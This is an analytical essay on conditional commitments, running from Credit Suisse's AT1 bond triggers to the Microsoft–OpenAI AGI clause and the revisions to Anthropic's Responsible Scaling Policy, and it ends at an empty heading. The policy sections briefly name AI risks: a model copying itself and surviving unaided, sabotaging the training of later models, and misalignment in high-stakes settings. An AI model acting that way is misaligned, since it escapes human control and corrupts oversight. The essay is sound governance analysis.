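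The bond case was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). The Supreme Court had just overturned the same lower court in a related dispute over the government's decision to cancel or cut the bonuses of Credit Suisse's top managers. It held that the lower court had read the law too narrowly and ignored the legislature's intent. *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) describes another decision that upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue. These rulings improve FINMA's chances on the question of legal powers, but they matter less for the meaning of the bond contract. Bondholders also have a stronger claim to property than managers have to a bonus.

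If the bondholders win, someone still has to work out who owes them money and how much. Clancy and Wilkes (2025) report in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt* that UBS could be liable for billions, or for nothing. The amount is also uncertain because the bonds were worth much less than their face value when the bank was on the brink of failure.

Another group of investors, who had owned $372 million of the bonds, missed the 30-day deadline for a Swiss appeal and sued Switzerland in New York. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against them in July 2026 in *Creditincome Limited v. The Swiss Confederation*. The judges accepted that Switzerland's loans and guarantees might count as commercial activity, for which foreign states can be sued. But they held that Switzerland was immune because it had also ordered Credit Suisse to sell itself and changed the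 law to make the sale possible, which only a government can do. Argentina had no such immunity when creditors sued over its debt, because private borrowers also issue bonds. A company that relies on a government's promise should therefore ask whether any court would hear its claim if the government broke the promise by passing a law.

### Why the ratio stayed high

A capital ratio depends on the book value of the bank's assets, which can be out of date. In autumn 2022 Credit Suisse announced a plan to raise 4 billion francs of new capital. About half of the benefit disappeared when the bank admitted that it would probably not earn enough to use some of the tax credits it had been counting as assets. The ratio also differed between parts of the group. The parent bank's ratio fell from 11.4% to 9.7% in one quarter, after it cut the value of its foreign subsidiaries by 8.6 billion francs, but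 the group's ratio showed little of this weakness.

The Swiss National Bank wants such bonds to convert into equity earlier, according to Business Recorder. That would help with a bank that loses money slowly, but even a 12% trigger would not have fired at Credit Suisse, whose capital ratio was 14%. A trigger for a bank run would have to use a different measure, such as deposit withdrawals or emergency borrowing. Depositors who knew about that trigger might rush to withdraw before it fired.

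Credit Suisse could also have acted without any trigger, because the bonds let it cancel interest payments at any time. Doing so would have saved about 1 billion francs a year. It kept paying, and it kept redeeming old bonds at the first opportunity, as investors expected. The Swiss National Bank explains that cancelling the interest might have frightened investors and made borrowing even harder. The bank that most needs such an option therefore has a strong reason not to use it, because using it would signal distress.

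### When the price itself is the trigger

Credit Suisse looked weak on market measures while its capital ratio still looked healthy. Share prices react to bad news much faster than accounts do, so some economists have proposed a trigger based on a bank's share price. Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang showed in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (2015) that such a trigger is circular, because the share price depends on whether investors expect the trigger to fire, and whether it fires depends on the share price.

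Suppose a bank has 10 million shares and contingent bonds worth 50 million francs, and the trigger fires if the share price is 7.50 francs or less. In the table, "net assets" means what remains for shareholders and bondholders after subtracting the bank's other debts.

| Net assets | What happens to the bonds if the trigger fires | Share price if it doesn't fire | Share price if it fires | Prices consistent with the trigger |
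|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | They become 10 million new shares | 8.00 | 6.50 | Both |
| 120 million | The bank writes them off | 7.00 | 12.00 | Neither |
| 130 million | They become 6.67 million new shares | 8.00 | 7.80 | Only 8.00 |
| 120 million | They become 6.67 million new shares | 7.00 | 7.20 | Only 7.20 |

In the first row, if investors expect no conversion, the shares are worth 8 francs and the trigger doesn't fire. If they expect a conversion, the shares are worth 6.50 and it fires. The bank's business is the same in both cases, so a rumour could be enough to set off the conversion. Bondholders would then hold half the shares, worth 65 million francs, instead of bonds worth 50 million, so they would gain from starting the rumour or from selling the bank's shares to push the price down.

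The second row has the opposite problem, because no price is consistent with the contract. If the trigger doesn't fire, the shares are worth 7 francs, so it should have fired. If it does fire, the write-off raises the price to 12 francs, so it shouldn't have. Credit Suisse's bonds were write-off bonds, so a share-price trigger would have suited them particularly badly.

Sundaresan and Wang concluded that a market trigger gives one clear result only if conversion transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders at the trigger price. The last two rows meet this condition, because 6.67 million shares at 7.50 francs are worth 50 million. But the condition is hard to meet in practice, because the market value of the bonds also changes daily. It also removes the penalty for shareholders, which was one reason to prefer conversion to a write-off.

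### Discretion, delay and the American rule of 1991

FINMA had known about Credit Suisse's problems for years. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews and listed 382 matters for the bank to fix, rating 113 of them high-risk or critical. It also raised its target for one of the bank's capital ratios from 14.3% to 18.2%, and later to 20%. But it could use the viability clause only when the bank was close to failing, so the contract was partly the reason for the long wait.

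The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s is better evidence that officials delay when they have a choice. American regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. In 1991 Congress responded with a system called prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories, mainly by their capital ratios. A bank in the third category, "undercapitalized", must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If a bank's tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets, regulators must generally close it or take control within 90 days.

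The rule seems to have made banks more careful at first. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had responded by raising their capital ratios without taking on more credit risk to compensate. The rule probably caused only part of the improvement, since other things changed in those years too, including international capital standards and a recovery in bank profits.

It performed much worse in the next crisis. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the bank failures since 2008. Every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that never went through it. The auditors concluded that capital ratios react too late and recommended that regulators consider other warning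 signs. Regulators told them that the process still had benefits, such as more orderly closures.

In March 2023, days before the Credit Suisse rescue, Silicon Valley Bank failed while still in the top capital category. Its capital ratio left out large losses on bonds it hadn't sold, and depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. ICMB's *Much Money, Little Capital, and Few Reforms* (2025), a study of that month's failures, describes how withdrawals led to solvency problems at the riskiest banks. In such a case, a trigger that fires only after a solvency problem appears will fire too late.

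A numerical rule still limits delay, because it obliges officials to act at some point even if they would prefer to wait. Officials also need the power to act earlier on other evidence. AI policies that use capability thresholds need to include the same power if a model can become dangerous in ways its tests don't measure. To survive a lawsuit, that power has to come from a clear statute or contract, and Switzerland amended its ordinance only on the day it needed to use the power.

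## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, then a research laboratory looking for a way to cover its costs. In return Microsoft could use and sell OpenAI's technology until OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that does most paid work better than people do. Microsoft eventually invested a total of $13 billion, making this the largest known contract tied to an AI milestone. The trigger was even vaguer than the "viability event" in Credit Suisse's bonds. The companies changed it several times and dropped it in April 2026, before anyone had declared that AGI had been built.

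### Why the clause was easy to sign

OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to become a product company. Instead, it proposed to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", according to the 2019 announcement quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). OpenAI kept AGI out of the licence because its charter committed it to making sure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Microsoft supplied cash and computing infrastructure, as The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts.

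Microsoft seems to have thought it was giving up little. In emails from 2018, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing, and that Elon Musk, one of its founders, was telling people OpenAI was close to big AGI breakthroughs. Most of Nadella's colleagues were sceptical, according to TechCentral.ie, though one feared that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff".

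Neither company published a probability, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the rights to AGI would be worth 1,000 to whichever company held them, and that OpenAI gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving during the contract while Microsoft gives it 2%. OpenAI then won't sell those rights for less than 300, and Microsoft won't pay more than 20. Suppose also that the rest of OpenAI's technology is worth 100 to Microsoft, and that licensing it costs OpenAI 50. OpenAI would need at least 350 for a licence to everything, but Microsoft would pay at most 120. If the licence leaves out AGI, any price between 50 and 100 would suit both companies.

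At a price of 75, both companies gain from the licence whatever the true chance of AGI. In that respect the clause was safer than an earn-out, where the payment depends on the event the buyer and seller disagree about.

Microsoft had more to lose from the AGI clause as the partnership grew. Nadella testified in 2026 that investing in OpenAI had been a "one-way door", because Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. It was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", as GeekWire reported from the courtroom. By the time Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, losing access to future models would have hurt it far more than in 2019.

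### A declaration by OpenAI's board

The 36-page contract of 2019 became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The definition does not specify whether "most" refers to the number of jobs or to the money they earn, or whether the system has to outperform an average worker or an expert.

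OpenAI's board alone decided whether a system met the definition of AGI. Ticong (2025) explains in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* that after a declaration, Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones. The adjudicator therefore belonged to the side that would gain from a declaration, whereas in Argentina's case it had belonged to the side that would lose if the condition was met.

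According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, and observers saw the power to declare AGI as a way for OpenAI to put pressure on Microsoft. Even the possibility of a declaration gave Microsoft a reason to make concessions. But a plainly false declaration would have been risky for OpenAI, because Microsoft could have sued and OpenAI still relied on Microsoft's computers.

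### The $100 billion definition

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft from losing its rights before OpenAI could repay it. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was making losses and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. An early declaration of AGI would therefore have been hard to defend.

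Profit is easier to measure than intelligence but is a poor proxy for it. A popular chatbot with advertising might earn $100 billion without being able to do most jobs. A system that could do most jobs might earn much less if competition from similar systems pushed prices down. The words "ability to generate" also meant that someone would have to forecast profits rather than read them from the accounts.

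The threshold may also have been rising. A Microsoft memo from January 2023 put the company's target return at $92 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). OpenAI would have needed $275 billion to pay every investor's target return. Neither figure exactly matches the reported $100 billion threshold. But if the threshold followed the investors' targets, it would have doubled in about four years, and OpenAI could have grown quickly without getting any closer to it.

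It is also unclear how much Microsoft still stood to lose from a declaration of AGI. Musk's lawyer said in court that the 2023 agreement had already extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. GeekWire, drawing on court documents, reports that until October 2025 a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Perhaps both accounts are true, and different events ended different rights.

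### The expert panel and the dates of October 2025

In 2025 each company needed something from the other. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and an investment led by SoftBank depended on it doing so by the end of the year. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but its 2019 contract let it veto such a change. The companies signed a non-binding memorandum on 11 September, which they announced in a joint statement (Microsoft, 2025), and a full agreement on 28 October.

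Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This addressed Microsoft's fear of a premature declaration, but the panel would find it very hard to decide whether AGI had been reached. The companies didn't say who would serve on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. By contrast, the British contract for multiple sclerosis drugs specified who would appoint each member of its panel. In a joint podcast, Nadella and OpenAI's Sam Altman showed that they didn't agree on a definition of AGI or a timeline. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, The Decoder reports.

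The companies also gave the panel less to decide. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Because of this long-stop date, a panel that wrongly refused to verify AGI could extend those rights by only a few years.

Microsoft would continue to receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period. This arrangement had no fixed end date, so OpenAI might go on sharing its revenue indefinitely if the panel never verified AGI. OpenAI therefore still had a reason to press for an early finding, and Microsoft had a reason to resist one.

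### Limits on Microsoft's computing power

The October agreement also lifted a ban on Microsoft pursuing AGI by itself, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030, according to The Decoder. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. But if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI had been declared, its models had to stay within compute thresholds. OpenAI described these as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today" but gave no number. "Size" here could mean the size of the computer or the training compute, which is the total number of calculations used in training.

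Either would be much easier to check than AGI. But a fixed limit becomes stricter over time because developers keep training larger models. If the limit were ten times the largest training run of 2025, and the largest runs grew fourfold each year, leading models would pass it in less than two years. Microsoft could then build on OpenAI's work for a while but would find it hard to overtake OpenAI that way. Because the limits applied only before a declaration of AGI, they also gave OpenAI a reason not to declare it too soon.

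Microsoft soon used its new freedom to launch its own frontier models, as Sweezy (2026) reported in June in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

### From "unchanged" to gone in two months

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion and become the only outside cloud company selling Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. The same day, Microsoft published a joint statement with OpenAI to reassure people that their agreement still stood. The statement confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. Most of it concerned who could sell what through which cloud, which was the more urgent disagreement. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the Amazon deal but took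 no legal action.

On 27 April the companies amended the contract again. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and in exchange no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resold. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft, but only until 2030 and up to a fixed total. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

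| Microsoft's right | October 2025: when it ends | April 2026: when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models and products | 2032, with or without AGI | 2032 |
| Use of research methods | Verified AGI or 2030, whichever is first | The announcement doesn't mention it |
| Exclusive licence | AGI | Ended immediately |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Verified AGI | 2030, or sooner if payments reach the cap |

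Willison and Foley both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or the compute thresholds, so part of the clause may survive in the contract's terms on research methods. But AGI no longer affects the payments or the exclusive licence.

### Why the companies preferred dates and a cap

No one has to rule on whether a date has passed, and checking a cap requires only a running total of payments. The cap also achieves part of what OpenAI wanted from the old clause, because it limits what Microsoft can take if OpenAI's technology becomes enormously valuable, without anyone having to decide whether that technology counts as AGI.

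The reported cap is $38 billion. In 2024 the revenue share was 20%, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*, and the amendment kept the percentage the same. At that rate OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. It earned a little over $20 billion in 2025. If its revenue stayed at that level, it would pay about $20 billion from 2026 to 2030, and the cap wouldn't matter. If its revenue rose to $100 billion a year, it would reach the cap in less than two years. (This assumes that the cap counts only payments from 2026 onwards.)

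Microsoft's shares in OpenAI reduced the conflict further. The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft about 27% of the new company and removed the old limits on its return, so it would profit from AGI as an owner even if it lost some rights as a customer. Shares also helped with a large disagreement about OpenAI's value. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, had valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, and Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, at $353 billion. A percentage stake is worth more if the optimist is right and less if the pessimist is, without any contractual trigger.

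Both companies also needed predictability. OpenAI was raising money from investors who would want to know how long it had to share its revenue with Microsoft. OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, so Microsoft would suffer if OpenAI had trouble raising money.

These substitutes work because Microsoft and OpenAI were mainly dividing money. A government that fears a dangerous capability can't simply replace the trigger with a date, because the capability might appear earlier. It could still use a date as a backstop, as the companies did for research methods in 2025.

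### Whether the clause failed

The clause can be seen as a failure. In almost seven years, the companies never published a test that could show whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI's power to declare AGI strained the partnership, and each attempt to fix the trigger left another problem. The companies then abandoned the clause as AI was becoming much more capable, the situation it was written for.

But by then the clause had already let Microsoft fund OpenAI at a time when the two companies would probably have struggled to agree on a price for AGI. If their forecasts converge, they no longer have that reason to leave AGI out of the deal. In the invented example, if Microsoft also comes to believe that AGI has a 30% chance, the rights are worth 300 to both companies. They can then agree on a price for those rights, and they have a good reason to do so because it avoids an argument over the definition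 of AGI.

The October 2025 agreement fits this explanation well. The panel would have been enough if Microsoft had worried only about a false declaration, but Microsoft also obtained rights to models built after AGI. Those rights are useful mainly if AGI arrives, so Microsoft had probably stopped treating AGI as remote. The April 2026 amendment fits less well, because OpenAI wanted to end exclusivity so it could sell through Amazon and other clouds, whether or not AGI was near.

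The clause therefore succeeded as a way to finance OpenAI, but it did much less for the public that OpenAI's charter was meant to serve. OpenAI first excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence, and the two companies later agreed to include it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation received a 26% stake worth nearly $200 billion by May 2026. The licence is also no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can offer its most advanced systems to others. But the foundation's money doesn't restore the original limit on Microsoft's access. If a safety commitment is meant to protect the public, the developer and one other signatory shouldn't be able to remove it by themselves.

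## Anthropic's promise to pause, and how it came to depend on rivals

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to change the AGI clause, but Anthropic could change its own safety promise alone. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop training and releasing more capable models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptably low. No government signed the policy or gave Anthropic anything in return. Anthropic decided whether the conditions for pausing had been met, and the policy offered nobody a remedy if the company broke or rewrote its promise.

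### Karnofsky's weapons example

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind such policies in 2023, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. His main example is a model that can stand in for a human expert on chemical or biological weapons. The trigger is the model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.

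If a model has this ability, its developer may release it only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also make it very unlikely that terrorists could obtain the weights, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can't meet both conditions must not release the model or even store it, so it would probably have to pause development once its models seem close to having this ability.

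Karnofsky thought that even people who doubt the ability will ever appear would accept this, because they would expect it to require little more than testing.

The testing is difficult, however. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which people without expertise would try to make a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Volunteers could instead do similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen, but that is slow and expensive. Researchers could also have a human expert play a future model, and use the transcripts to write quicker tests. The cheapest method is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A poor score suggests the model is far from the trigger, but a good score proves little, because answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon. Karnofsky therefore suggested a buffer, so that the safeguards apply when tests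 show the model is close to having the ability.

He also suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause that would let a developer stop following its commitment if someone who wasn't following it came close to building a more capable model.

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It required strong protection against misuse and enough security that criminals or terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet say which safeguards such models would need. If a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause.

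In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy shifted the burden of proof. Anthropic no longer had to run tests named in advance, but it had to make a positive case that each model was still far enough below the thresholds. This became hard to do for biology. Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, though the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Anthropic therefore has no single measure of biological risk comparable to a bank's capital ratio, which is at least a number, though it may be the wrong one to watch, as it was at Credit Suisse.

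When Anthropic was unsure whether a model needed the stricter safeguards, it applied them anyway, and it activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. This is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a developer does, although it rests on the company's account of its own motives. We learn little from it about the promise to pause, because Anthropic could afford the ASL-3 safeguards and had them ready, so it never had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise.

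### Requirements that changed before they applied

Anthropic's update log (2026) and the policy's own changelogs record several requirements that the company loosened when they had begun to cause difficulty or soon would.

| Date | Before the change | After the change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive unaided triggers stricter safeguards | The same ability triggers more testing and faster preparation | Anthropic had decided that this ability didn't call for ASL-3 |
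| October 2024 | Full testing every three months | Full testing every six months | The latest tests had been three days late |
| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state | ASL-3 took effect days later |
| 24 February 2026 | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher requires a written case that its risks are acceptable | No such requirement | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said this ability was becoming harder to rule out |

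Each change has a defence. For instance, rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities, and Anthropic's newer reports may contain some of the analysis that the written case would have required. But in the last two rows, Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it was about to become burdensome. An outsider can't tell from the log whether Anthropic had learned that the old rule was mistaken or found that it couldn't comply.

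In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects every leading developer to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act as though a threshold had been crossed when a model is obviously dangerous in the way the rule tried to measure. He would rather they honoured thresholds even when a crossing doesn't seem to count. If a company follows its rule only when it already agrees with the result, the rule gives outsiders little protection against the company's mistakes.

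### What version 3.0 removed

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Version 3.0 dropped this language and with it the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Version 3.0 didn't lower any safeguard already in place. The commitments it weakened concerned future models. For example, Anthropic had promised that once its models became capable enough, its security would be strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing their weights. Version 3.0 made this only a recommendation.

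Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
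| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise governments on detection | Show the same for better-resourced attackers, probably with security against hostile states |
| Sabotage important systems, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the overall risk | Show that the models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
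| Automate or greatly accelerate research | Attempt ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, and test alignment and safeguards more thoroughly | Show that neither states nor the company's own leaders could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

The middle column mostly describes work, and the right-hand column the results. A developer could log every step of its research and still build a model it can't control. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage but doesn't guarantee it. For automated research, the most demanding case, it promises only to carry out its plans.

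A Frontier Safety Roadmap describes those plans in more detail, as a list of goals with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress and can change the goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

### Why Anthropic gave up pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research.

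Whether this is right depends on how much that research helps. In an invented example, four careless developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and a careful one has a 1% chance. Their combined risk is 8.7%. If the careful developer pauses, its own 1% disappears, but so does research that was making the others safer. The combined risk then rises to 9.6% if the others' risks increase to 2.5% each, but falls to 8.5% if they increase to only 2.2%. If all five stop, the risk is zero. A company that earns money by continuing has a reason to overestimate how much its research helps.

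The example also leaves out how governments might react. Williams and Freund think a real pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have prompted collective action. A report that calls the risks unacceptable but defends releasing the model would get much less attention.

Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments and other developers to act by showing them the evidence when a model crossed one of its thresholds. But ambiguous test results made a weak case, and by its account American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to implement alone. A report by the research institute RAND described security against attacks by the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

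The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. Version 3.0 weakens that incentive by reducing what Anthropic must do after such a declaration, but the promise also protects the public less.

The policy had some success as an example. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, and California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks in writing laws that require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The laws mostly require disclosure, and they didn't give Anthropic the assurance it wanted that rivals would have to pause when it did.

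### Whether the promise was always conditional

Critics reply that if the promise depended on rivals, Anthropic should have said so from the start. The 2023 version had a very narrow exception, under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help in defence. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have qualified.

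The October 2024 version broadened the exception considerably. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and that it would then press the US government to regulate. From then on the written promise was conditional, but the policy's opening still described it as a commitment not to train or deploy.

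Many people took that description at face value. Some critics say that Anthropic employees told them the policy bound the company in advance, and that people made career decisions because they believed it. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. He adds that his own writing had long discussed escape clauses, and that he had hoped voluntary policies would lead to regulation, not to one company stopping alone.

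The critics are right about the first year, when nothing in the policy suggested that ordinary competition would release Anthropic from it. For the period after October 2024, their complaint is mainly that the exception was in a footnote, where it was easy to miss. That matters because a government might put off regulating if it believes that a developer has already promised to stop. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest change to a commitment it wouldn't have kept. That's a good reason to prefer version 3.0 to keeping the old wording in 2026, but Anthropic could have been just as honest in 2023.

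### When rivals' conduct requires a delay

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains the promises that still depend on competitors. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic initially defined such a speedup as two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Condition | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and release as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
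| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

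None of these conditions covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so in that case Anthropic has no duty to delay, however dangerous its own model is. The policy says that this situation hasn't yet arisen but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

The second condition is also hard to meet because it requires evidence about every relevant competitor. If four are close to building such a model, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all four can is 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that all four could, and much of the information would be inside those companies. A single secretive rival could keep the condition from applying, even if it were careful.

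Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind. With perfect information, the two rules might often lead to the same result. But when nobody knows what rivals are doing, the strict safeguards apply only under the old rule.

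If every developer adopted the second condition, they could all wait for one another, because none would have to provide strong protection until all the others already had it. Anthropic hopes to avoid this by showing its work and encouraging others to do the same, but a joint agreement with a common starting date would solve the problem more directly.

### Clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main rivals also began with fairly firm wording. Under the early frameworks that the Carnegie Endowment paper describes, OpenAI could release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could keep developing only those at "high" or lower. Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning level too early, the company would pause development or release, or add other protective steps instead.

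OpenAI and Google DeepMind both added clauses about competitors to their safety frameworks in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April, lets the company reduce a safeguard if it can confirm that another developer has built or released a model with similarly dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is much vaguer, and says that the company's use of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

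OpenAI's wording is the strictest of the three. It applies only after an event has happened, whereas Anthropic's 2024 footnote also applied to a rival that was on track to pass a threshold. DeepMind's clause names no event and sets no minimum. OpenAI's minimum is still relative, because OpenAI only has to be safer than the developer it is responding to. If several companies followed that rule, the most careless one could lead all the others to lower their safety to just above its own.

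### Risk reports and outside review

To make up for the weaker promises, version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's public models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must state which thresholds it thinks it has crossed, whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

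The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must also approve it.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and has redactions so significant that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. Version 3.2, from April 2026, let the trust demand a review at any time and veto the choice of reviewers. The trust is part of Anthropic's own governance and doesn't work for a competitor or the government.

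Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 disclosed a gap in the company's classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The failure concerned whether a safeguard kept working, while the old promise depended on whether Anthropic had installed one.

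Reviewers have also disagreed with Anthropic. In its first report, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

The terms of access have limited what reviewers can tell the public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though it made no cuts. They expected different terms in future. Anthropic gave reviewers much more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative,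 to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers could not check much of the evidence behind them.

### The threshold of November 2026

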